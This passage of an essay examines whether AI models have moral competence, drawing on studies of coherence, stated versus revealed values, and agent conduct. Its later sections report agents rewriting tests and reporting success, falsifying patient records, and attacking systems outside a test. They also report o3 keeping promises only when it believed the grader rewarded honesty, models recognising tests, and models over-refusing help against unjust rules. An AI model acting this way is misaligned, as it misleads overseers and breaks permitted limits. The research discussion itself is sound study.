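| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues stress that this structure is weak, and only GPT-5.2 often applied a ranking firmly. But 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. There are over two million ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so a model that picked every winner at random would pass the majority test about once in 416 sets.

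Swapping the two acts has a more damaging effect. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, it changed either the ranking or the way the judgements failed to form one. Some changes were slight. In the most severe block, GPT-5.2 only reversed the order of its fifth and sixth acts, spraying graffiti on a courthouse and a drunk man offering sex to everyone in a bar. Others nearly reversed the whole ranking. In the fifth block, Gemini put whipping the pony at the top and the coach's celebration at the bottom before the swap, and the opposite after it.

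That reversal is strange even for a model that favours one position. If a model always picked the act that came first, its ranking would follow the order in which the researchers listed the acts, but Gemini's original ranking looks like a sensible moral judgement. The researchers may have matched the swapped answers to the wrong acts, which would be worth checking.

Most of the disorder disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then passed both the majority test and the mixture test. Their rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, which is also how most people rank them. Wasson and colleagues call this result an artefact and say that the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' individual sets. This is wrong for GPT-5.2, whose average ranking is the same as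 the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders.

Averaging over the two orders also has some merit, because it may cancel much of the model's preference for the first or second position and show what it would otherwise have chosen. Averaging over the six blocks is harder to defend, since they contain different acts, and a judge may reasonably think that one betrayal is worse than another.

The five models also answered without reasoning steps, because the researchers needed the probabilities of the first token. People might also do badly if they had to judge instantly which of two acts was worse, 252 times. Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a model weighs moral reasons, because a model that ranked acts by how often newspapers mention them would also give transitive answers.

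### Making one option better

Suppose a model prefers a well for a village to a library for a town. If the well's water turns out to be cleaner than expected, the model should still prefer the well. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test of coherence on this idea.

They took 100 statements about the world and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, to make a "ladder" of seven steps. A model then chose between each step and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. For every ladder and comparison statement, this gives seven win rates, $p_1$ to $p_7$. The model passes if they never fall:

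$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7.$$

A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes. If the fifth rate were 0.45, the curve would fail, because the model would have chosen a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows the percentage of these 3,000 curves that passed for six models, with reasoning switched off and on.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
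|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they ranked them in the intended order about 97% of the time. So disagreement about what counts as an improvement doesn't fully explain the failures. They are more like the inconsistency of a shopper who says that a ripe pear is better than an unripe one, but who would give up an apple only for the unripe pear.

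Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that models' values become more coherent as they get larger. These results don't support that, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model considerably, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that Wasson and colleagues might have found more order if their models had been able to reason.

The test is harsh because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. Across all the models, about 77% of the curves showed a statistically significant trend, but only about 60% passed. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted the models' choices from the step and the comparison statement, and the predictions were much worse when they shuffled the steps. The test is also lenient, because a flat line passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates changed little from step to step, and with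 reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend. A flat line can be reasonable if the comparison statement is much better or much worse than all seven steps, but it can also mean that the model didn't take the improvement into account.

Ajayi and colleagues also found less coherence on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. However, each of these categories contained only one to four ladders. Many of the other ladders concerned American politics or personal finances, so the study shows more about preferences in general than about moral judgement. Lazar adds that he doesn't expect models' real choices to follow the preferences they state in such a test.

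### Moral ventriloquism

These studies find too little order in models' judgements, but *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* finds models' explanations suspiciously similar. The paper uses six stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied dilemmas such as whether a man called Heinz may steal a drug to save his wife. In March 2026, researchers used an AI judge to sort more than 600 answers to such dilemmas into these stages.

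They placed 86% of the answers at stages 5 and 6, against roughly 20% for people, and only 10% at stage 4, which is about law and social order and accounts for about half of people's reasoning. This was true of small models as well as large ones, and telling models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. The researchers' argument for "moral ventriloquism" runs roughly as follows:

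1. If models had really developed moral reasoning, their explanations would follow the human path, becoming more advanced as models grew and settling mostly at stage 4.
2. The explanations don't follow that path.
3. Therefore models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning.

There seems to be little reason to accept the first premise. Children start with simple reasons because they know little about other people's points of view, and less about courts and constitutions, whereas a model learns from the start from text written mostly by adults. AlphaProof's proofs are valid even though it never counted on its fingers, as children do before they learn algebra. And comparing finished models of different sizes doesn't show how any one of them developed, just as measuring the heights of 13 adults doesn't show how they grew.

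Reasons from the top two stages aren't suspicious in themselves either, since most professors of ethics would probably give them too. Developers may well have trained models to use lofty language that has little to do with their verdicts, but we can't tell whether they have from the stage of the models' reasons. It also isn't suspicious in itself that each model's reasons stayed at much the same stage across all six dilemmas. A judge can appeal to people's rights in both a theft case and a custody case and still be responding to the details of each.

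A mismatch between reasons and choices would be better evidence of ventriloquism. The researchers found that reasons and choices mostly matched across all the models, with the largest mismatches in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave high-stage reasons for what looked like lower-stage choices. But Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and a reason at any stage can support either choice. Heinz might steal the drug because he respects human life or because he is afraid of his wife's brothers. A better test would be whether the principle a model cites supports its choice. Studies of faithfulness come closer to showing whether the principle played any part in that choice.

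### People are incoherent too

People also contradict themselves. Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which the order of the cases changed people's moral judgements, but they consider it unsettled whether such effects are larger in models. In studies that compared people and models directly, people tended to do better. Cheung and colleagues found stronger biases in models, and the people in Schröder and colleagues' study noticed the changes in meaning that GPT-4o-mini missed. Earlier research, using tests that allow for some variation, has also found that people's moral judgements are transitive. Ajayi and colleagues tested only models on the ladders, so nobody knows how people would do on them.

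The comparison with people is a good reply to the claim that models can't understand morality because they contradict themselves. A magistrate who is harsher after a bad night's sleep still understands what is wrong with theft. The comparison is a much weaker reply to doubts about whether we should rely on models. Lazar points out that when people's own judgement wavers, they are still restrained by other things, such as institutions that hold them to account and the reactions of those around them. Defendants can appeal against the magistrate's decision, for example. He also thinks that we shouldn't limit our ambitions for AI to what people manage.

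Suppose the woman whose father has dementia asks her sister for advice on Monday and on Friday, and gets opposite answers. She will point this out, and her sister will have to explain what changed her mind or admit that she isn't sure. If the woman asks a model instead and starts a new conversation on Friday, it may have no record of what it wrote on Monday, but she can show it both answers and ask which is right.

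Neither Wasson and colleagues nor Ajayi and colleagues gave their models that chance, although it is close to what Lazar means by coherence. If a model found a real difference between the two questions, or gave up one answer for a reason that it then applied to her brother's promise as well, that would be decent evidence that it was weighing something. If it apologised and sided with whichever answer she seemed to prefer, she would have good reason not to rely on either answer.

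## Whether models act on their moral judgements

A model could give the woman the same careful advice on Monday and Friday and still behave badly when carrying out a task itself. In Lazar's terms, it would have analytical competence with moral reasons but lack the practical competence to act on them. His group has mostly studied analytical competence, though he thinks aligning AI depends much more on practical competence. The difference matters more now that models work as agents, editing files and running programs with little supervision.

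Suppose an AI agent has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. The agent can't find the fault, so it rewrites the tests to accept whatever the program does, and reports success. In another conversation, someone asks the same model whether an engineer may do this, and it answers that doing so would be dishonest. Philosophers disagree about whether acting against a stated moral judgement shows that a person doesn't really hold it, so the model may still think that rewriting the tests is dishonest.

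### Judging an act wrong without caring

Internalists about moral motivation hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat moved not to do it. Externalists think that someone can make the judgement without being moved, and that the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to do right.

The externalists' favourite example is the amoralist. Dan, for example, pads his expense claims. He agrees that this is wrong and can explain who loses by it, but feels no reluctance. The philosopher David Brink argued that we can imagine such a person, so internalism must be false. Internalists usually reply, as sentimentalists do about psychopaths, that when Dan calls the padding wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong.

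His colleague Priya also thinks that padding claims is wrong. She hesitates over the form, adds a taxi ride she never took, and feels bad about it afterwards. She is weak-willed, and internalists can easily explain her behaviour, because her judgement does motivate her, though not enough to stop her. People with severe depression are harder for them to explain, since they may know what they ought to do and feel no motivation to do it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith therefore defended a weaker claim, that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

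Smith's main argument is that a good person's motivation reliably follows her judgement. If you convince her that she should vote for the other party, she will want to vote for it. Externalists can explain this by saying that she has a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that a good person cares directly about her friends and about honesty, and that caring only about doing right is a kind of fetish. This objection seems harsh on people who don't yet know what is right and want to find out.

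If a model condemns cheating but nothing holds it back from cheating, a strict internalist will say that it has only produced the words, without judging that cheating is wrong. A model that cheats only after honest methods fail may be more like Priya. An externalist can say that the model fully understands what is wrong with cheating, as Dan does with his expenses, and lacks only the motivation to avoid it. Cheating therefore counts against a model's moral understanding only if some form of internalism is true, but it counts against the model's practical competence on either view.

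Dan and Priya both know what they are doing, but an agent that rewrites tests may not have recognised this as cheating. If it didn't, the dispute about motivation doesn't apply to its case.

### Whether stated values predict choices

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues measured both kinds of preference in ten models from 2024 and 2025 and in 47 people. They used a standard questionnaire to score how much each respondent cared about ten values, such as security, benevolence and power. Then they presented dilemmas based on 3,000 Reddit posts, offered four actions that each expressed a different value, and counted how often respondents chose each value.

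The correlation between stated values and choices averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would mean that stated values predicted choices perfectly. The ten models also made almost identical choices, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro's questionnaire answers about its values differed noticeably from the others'.

This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it sounds. Someone who loves adventure may sensibly advise a stranger with large debts to keep his job. The choices were also only answers to multiple-choice questions, so the study compared two kinds of statement rather than statements with actions.

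Models can misdescribe even the choices they have just made. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found patterns in models' choices that predicted about 80% of new choices, but the factor a model named as most important matched the pattern only 61% of the time.

### Cheating on the job

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents real files to work on and a target that was hard to meet honestly. In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its instructions forbid it to recruit anyone who doesn't meet the medical criteria, but the trial needs 50 invitations a day and only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided that the other 25 patients' test results were probably data entry errors, and replaced them with invented results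 that met the criteria.

Across 40 scenarios, each in two versions, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. For most of the 12 models it was at least 25%. Models often judged afterwards that their own conduct had been unethical, but they may not have made that judgement while they were working. Minimax's excuse about data entry errors suggests how a model might avoid making it. People who are tempted make similar excuses. An excuse could be a sign that the rule influences the model, since Dan wouldn't bother to make one, but the model may just have reproduced the way people write when they falsify records.

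The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence from closer to the moment of decision. In its computer security tests, a model must follow set rules while hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some runs, for example by attacking systems outside the test. When AISI asked the models about this afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The closest parallels here to Dan or Priya are the runs in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

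The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of 475 runs of hacking tests, and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. The same Claude model committed no violations in 80 runs of the workplace scenarios. Perhaps falsifying patients' records is easy to recognise as wrong, while in a hacking test the model is asked to break in, and the rules only limit where. Whatever the reason, the rate from one kind of test doesn't measure a model's honesty in general.

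The newest figures cover a wider range than AISI's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (the match with Grok 4.20's figure is a coincidence). The test has 25 scenarios, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance can't explain a range that wide.

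Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some of this behaviour could be carelessness. Gray Swan's rates also don't measure what the models think of cheating, but any of these models would very probably condemn it if asked. If so, knowing that a model condemns cheating barely helps us predict whether it will cheat in 1% of runs or 60%.

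### Training that teaches models to please the grader

One possible cause of cheating is how developers train agents. An automated grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well. A model might learn to do the task properly, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. When the grader rewards honest work, both lead to the same behaviour.

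Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

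| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The two preferences had to conflict, because a model that learned only that the grader likes honesty might infer that everyone else does too. The researchers conveyed the grader's preference through documents instead of stating it in the question, because models can recognise such a statement as a test.

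The late version nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty. In this it resembled Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest out of self-interest. The result concerns unreleased versions of a model from 2025, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But it shows that more training of this kind can make a model's good conduct depend more on what it expects the grader to reward. The effect also seems related to cheating. A version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that was trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

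### Refusing to help with unjust rules

A model can also fail to act on a reason by being too obedient. In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), the GPT models seemed to do this when users wanted help getting round unjust or absurd rules. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the experiment's 1,290 requests in the style of internet forum posts. In one, a journalist wants to evade an authoritarian government's censorship. Other requests involved rules set by landlords, schools, employers, churches and families.

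In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In each of the others, one of four things undermined it:

- whoever made it had no authority to do so;
- the rule itself was unfair, arbitrary or obsolete;
- someone was applying it unfairly, for instance to things done before it existed;
- the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

AI judges removed cases where a politically moderate person wouldn't immediately agree that the rule was unjust, and cases where the user's method, such as forgery, gave a model a separate reason to refuse. Two people then reviewed 200 of the final cases and accepted 98%.

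The researchers put the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4 sorted the responses into those that helped, those that flatly refused and those that deflected, by offering sympathy or suggesting a lawyer without giving the help requested. If deflections are counted as refusals, the models refused 75.4% of the requests about defective rules and about 96% of the control requests.

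Refusal rates differed a lot between model families. The GPT-5.4 models refused between 89% and 92% of requests for help getting around defective rules, and letting the main model reason first made almost no difference. Grok 4 refused only 42% of these requests, but it also refused only 66.5% of the control requests. No model, not even Claude or Gemini, both helped users get around most of the defective rules and refused to help them get around the good ones.

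Whether Grok distinguishes good rules from bad ones better than other models do depends on the measure. Its refusal rates for the two differ by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average of about 20. But it was less than twice as likely to help users get around a bad rule as a good one, while the models as a whole were nearly six times as likely. The second measure supports Pattison and colleagues' conclusion that Grok is more permissive than the others but no more discriminating.

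Lazar's description of the cases as ones where helping would do no harm is too strong. An automated check found that 57.4% of the requests about defective rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, for example about computer security, though the check may have flagged too many. The models still refused 59.6% of the time in the remaining cases, so danger doesn't explain most of the pattern.

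The researchers think it more likely that the models recognise an unjust rule but fail to act on that judgement than that they fail to recognise it. The models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of their responses about defective rules, against 4.5% in the control cases, and more than half of the refusals included such a discussion. Lazar blames post-training, and suspects that in OpenAI's case the problem comes from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The differences between companies support his view, since it would be surprising if GPT-5.4 were so much worse than Claude at recognising an unjust rule.

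But a response counted as discussing the rule if it treated the matter as open, even if it concluded that the rule was fine. Human reviewers also found that GPT-5.4 too often gave models credit for this. Nobody varied the training, either. Comparing one model before and after its safety training would be a much better test of whether the training is the cause.

A model can also have a good reason to refuse. It has only the user's account, and tenants who call a landlord's rule absurd are sometimes wrong. The stories in the test were true by design, but a model had no way to check that. It might have judged that the rule was unjust if the account was accurate, and still thought it wiser to suggest a lawyer. That would be caution rather than weakness of will. Lazar would like to know how many of these requests would get a helpful answer on a real forum, which would at least show whether people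 are less cautious.

### What developers now try to instil

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have moved away from long lists of rules. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons in Claude's constitution instead, because it worries about what a model might learn from a narrow rule. If Claude had to recommend professional help whenever someone raised an emotional topic, even when this didn't help the person, it might learn to put protecting itself above helping.

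OpenAI described a similar change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The update dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and organised the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI is also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter. The GPT-5.4 models in *Blind Refusal* came before this revision, so their refusal rates don't show how models trained on it would behave.

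Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits on when a model acts on its own moral judgement. Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical views, and OpenAI keeps its models within boundaries that it sets. A model that follows an instruction it thinks is mistaken may therefore be doing what its developers intended. Similarly, a nurse who follows a hospital protocol she disagrees with isn't necessarily weak-willed, because she may think that nurses shouldn't each decide which protocols to follow.

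### Whether a trained disposition can be a reason

Even if such training works perfectly, a sceptic may say that the model is honest only because of its training, and so isn't honest for a reason. But "because" can introduce two kinds of explanation. Suppose Salma finds a wallet and returns it because the owner will need his cards. She cares about such things because her parents brought her up to. The second explanation doesn't make the first false. To find out whether she acted for the owner's sake, we would ask whether she would have returned the wallet if nobody would ever know. The late version of o3 failed a similar test with its promise. Another model might pass it, and then it would be no objection that its honesty came from training.

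Training does differ from upbringing, because developers shape nearly all of a model's dispositions and can change them again later, while parents influence a child who already wants things and may later reject what they taught her. If a surgeon had secretly altered Salma's brain to make her return wallets, we would hesitate to praise her, mainly because we would doubt that she deserved the credit. But if the alteration had made her care about the owner, so that she refused to give the wallet to a thief who claimed it, she would still be returning it for the owner's sake.

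Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, often before they understand the reasons for them. But he held that someone acts justly in the full sense only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and stable character. This doesn't rule out a character formed by training, but that character would have to be very firm.

Some current agents fall well short of acting on their moral judgements. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. They may have taken the acceptance as permission, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which is harder to excuse.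 In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Many people would also pad their expenses if everyone else in their office did, and we wouldn't conclude that they had never understood why it was wrong.

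## What would count as evidence for or against

If an agent never cheated, even when every agent around it did, someone could still doubt that it understood why cheating is wrong. People can raise the same doubt about a model that gives excellent moral advice. Ned Block's hypothetical conversation machine, which looks up every reply in a table, makes the doubt hard to dismiss.

### The machine with every reply

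In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block limits the conversation to an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists all those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out how a particular person would reply. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. If asked about Ruth and Sam, it would give the right verdict in all three versions. Yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

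Nobody could build this machine. Block himself reckons that an hour's talk allows something like $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long such a machine could last. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A machine that can store $N$ bits will run out of replies after

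$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7}$$

seconds. If storage filled the whole universe at an absurdly generous density, $N$ would be about $5 \times 10^{183}$ and the machine would last 37 seconds. Signals also take time to cross the store, which cuts this to 27 seconds. A sphere of storage with a radius of one mile, at a more realistic density, would last less than six.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence were the capacity to give sensible replies, even an imaginary machine with that capacity would be intelligent. This seems right, but behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence without being what intelligence consists in. As Shieber argues, in the actual universe a few minutes of sensible conversation are excellent evidence that nobody is looking up the replies in a table.

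Some philosophers dispute Block's account of the machine. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) points out that programmers needn't write the replies themselves, because they could automatically convert a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind into a table. He thinks the table might be as intelligent as the original program, only with a shorter lifespan. One could answer that any thinking happened during the conversion and that the table only stores the results.

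### A model that has read the answers

A language model is far too small to be Block's table, which stores a reply for every possible conversation, and people regularly ask it things that nobody has asked before. But, as May worries, its training data probably includes many discussions of moral questions, and it may have learned only to write like people who understand those questions. Haas, May and their colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their roadmap for testing moral competence, published in *Nature* in February 2026.

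*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that nothing about how language models are built guarantees that the processes behind their moral answers resemble the reasoning those answers seem to express. But requiring resemblance to human reasoning may be asking too much. Block imagines Martians who talk and behave as we do but whose psychology works quite differently. He thinks denying that they are intelligent would be chauvinism. His argument excludes one way of producing replies from counting as intelligent, but leaves many others open. A model could likewise use a process found in no human brain to respond to the fact that Sam released Ruth from her promise.

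### The tests that the roadmap proposes

To address the facsimile problem, the roadmap proposes asking adversarial questions that models haven't seen before and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. UAB Reporter mentions an example about artificial insemination that makes a father "his own half-brother", though presumably the child is the one who becomes the father's half-brother. If a man can't have children and his own father donates the sperm, the baby will be his son in the family and his half-brother by descent.

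Few people have written about a man donating sperm to his son and his son's wife. Stories in which a man makes his son's wife pregnant are usually about incest or betrayal, but a donation through a clinic needn't involve either. A model that condemns the donation as incest has probably reacted to the words the case shares with those stories.

*Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a Stanford class, turns a case like this into a matched pair. In both versions the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. Most people will condemn the first and find the second at least much better. But the pair changes several things at once, so a model that gets both right might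 be reacting to the sex, the pressure, the secrecy or just the word "insists". Changing one thing at a time would be more informative. If the father donates through the clinic but the wife deceives her husband about it, a competent model should object to the deception without calling the donation incest.

Changing one thing at a time is close to what the roadmap proposes for the second problem it identifies, moral multidimensionality. Many considerations bear on a moral question, and they affect one another's importance. It therefore suggests questions with replaceable details, some relevant, such as whether the husband has agreed, and some irrelevant, such as which city the clinic is in.

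Researchers also need to repeat each question in different wordings and formats, because they can't detect inconsistent answers using only one version. The roadmap cites a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or choose from a list.

Its last problem, pluralism, has no such remedy, because moral norms differ between cultures. Some religious traditions reject donated sperm, so a model that advises a believer against using it may be taking the right things into account. The roadmap suggests that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort. Someone would still have to decide which answers are acceptable in each culture, and people in the same culture disagree about that too.

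### Messier cases and better reasons

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of AI models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and three-quarters compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd-workers. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

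They also object that nearly all the studies presented neat cases. They would rather use unfiltered material, such as the full record of what an AI agent saw and did, with nothing marked as important. For instance, a model might help the confused aunt's family with a month of shopping lists, appointments and bank alerts. Nobody asks it a moral question, but every Friday the aunt withdraws £300 after the same man visits. If the model raised this unprompted, it would have done something that neat cases can't test.

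Snoswell and colleagues want to know whether a model is reasonable, rather than whether it reaches a single correct verdict. A reasonable model stays within the range of defensible views, supports its verdicts with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. They also want models that can adapt, within limits, to the moral outlook of the people they serve. That would make a model more useful, but it would be weak evidence that the model understands, since a good imitator could adapt too.

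The survey covers papers found by July 2025. Later studies have filled some of the gaps, including the lack of tests with distractions and tests that use philosophers' criteria.

### How much a good answer is worth

A result is strong evidence of competence only if it would be much more likely from a competent model than from an imitator. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{competent} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{imitating} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{competent})}{P(\text{imitating})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{competent})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{imitating})}.$$

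Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is morally competent, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model then writes a fluent moral essay. She would expect such an essay 95% of the time from a competent model and 90% of the time from an imitator, so she multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. This raises her estimate from 20% to about 21%.

Then she gives the model a set of unfamiliar matched cases, which she thinks a competent model would get right 80% of the time and an imitator 30%. If the model succeeds, she multiplies her odds that it is competent by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7, which raises her probability from 20% to 40%. If it fails, she multiplies the original odds by 0.20/0.70, which lowers her probability from 20% to about 7%.

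Three such successes would multiply the odds by 19 and raise Nadia's estimate from 20% to 83%, but only if an imitator had a 30% chance of passing each time, regardless of earlier results. If a shortcut got the imitator through the first set, it will probably work on the next two, so passing those would add little evidence. Nadia would learn more from a different kind of test.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about the 30% estimate. Someone who thinks that wide reading would get an imitator through unfamiliar cases 70% of the time will multiply the odds by only 1.1 when a model succeeds. This may explain much of the disagreement between Lazar and May. Researchers could narrow it by deliberately building imitators, for example by training a small model to write moral essays and then testing it on the matched cases.

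### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists what each kind of test could show. In the last column, "people" means ordinary adults, and most entries are estimates.

| Evidence | Result that favours competence | Result that favours imitation | How it can mislead | Would most people pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases | Sound verdicts and reasons where familiar words point the wrong way | The verdict that usually goes with those words | The training data may contain something similar; an AI judge may reward fluent style | Yes, if the case is clear |
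| Relevant and irrelevant changes | The verdict follows the facts that matter and ignores the rest | Rewording moves it, or a decisive fact doesn't | The answer format may cause the change; a detail meant to be irrelevant may matter | Mostly, with some lapses |
| Internal interventions | Removing the model's representation of a promise changes its verdict in the right cases | The verdict stays the same, though the model cites the promise | Researchers may have found a representation of the word only; a strong push may cause behaviour that never occurs normally | Unknown, since nobody can test people this precisely |
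| Coherence over many cases | Verdicts fit together, and the model revises one for a reason it then applies elsewhere | Conflicts that the model can't explain, or settles by agreeing with the user | A crude rule is coherent too | On lenient tests, yes |
| Conduct when unobserved | The model keeps to its judgements when it expects no reward or check | It behaves well only when it expects a check | The model may recognise the test; good conduct may be mere habit | Many would lapse sometimes |

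Intervening on a model's internal workings could give the most direct evidence of whether it meets May's definition of competence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* notes that researchers can trace causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations.

Until they can, matched cases are probably the best practical test. They also reduce the need for AI judges, because a researcher can see whether a verdict changed without rating the quality of an essay. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes a similar test for its charge of ventriloquism, using pairs of cases that would show whether a model's choices match its justifications. If a model says it is telling the truth out of respect for the husband, it should also tell him in the version where the truth embarrasses everyone else.

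### When the model knows it is a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and this problem for tests of conduct grows as models improve. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether they could tell which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and among each company's models, the newest did best.

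Some models also mention that they might be in a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% of the time to 80% during training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

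A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because nobody gets hurt in a simulation. So when an agent cheats in a simulated office, the result could overstate or understate how much it would cheat in a real one. A perfect record in the simulation may also fail to predict how the agent would behave in a real office.

Recognising a test does less to weaken the evidence from unfamiliar cases, because knowing that you are sitting an exam doesn't tell you the answers. It would help a model only if the model could also work out which answer the examiner wanted. Clever Hans, a horse pictured in Moore and Gottlieb's slides, seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. He was watching his questioners, who relaxed slightly when he had tapped his hoof the right number of times, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. A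 moral question should therefore give no sign of which verdict its author favours.

To assess conduct, researchers can study records of real use, though nobody controls the circumstances. They can also intervene inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which such an intervention weakened the effects of test awareness and made a model behave more as it does in ordinary use. A third method, which Højmark and colleagues used with o3, is to change what the model believes its grader wants. None of these methods can guarantee that a model thinks nobody is checking, but if it behaved the same way under all three, it would be harder to believe that it was pretending.

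### Whether people could pass

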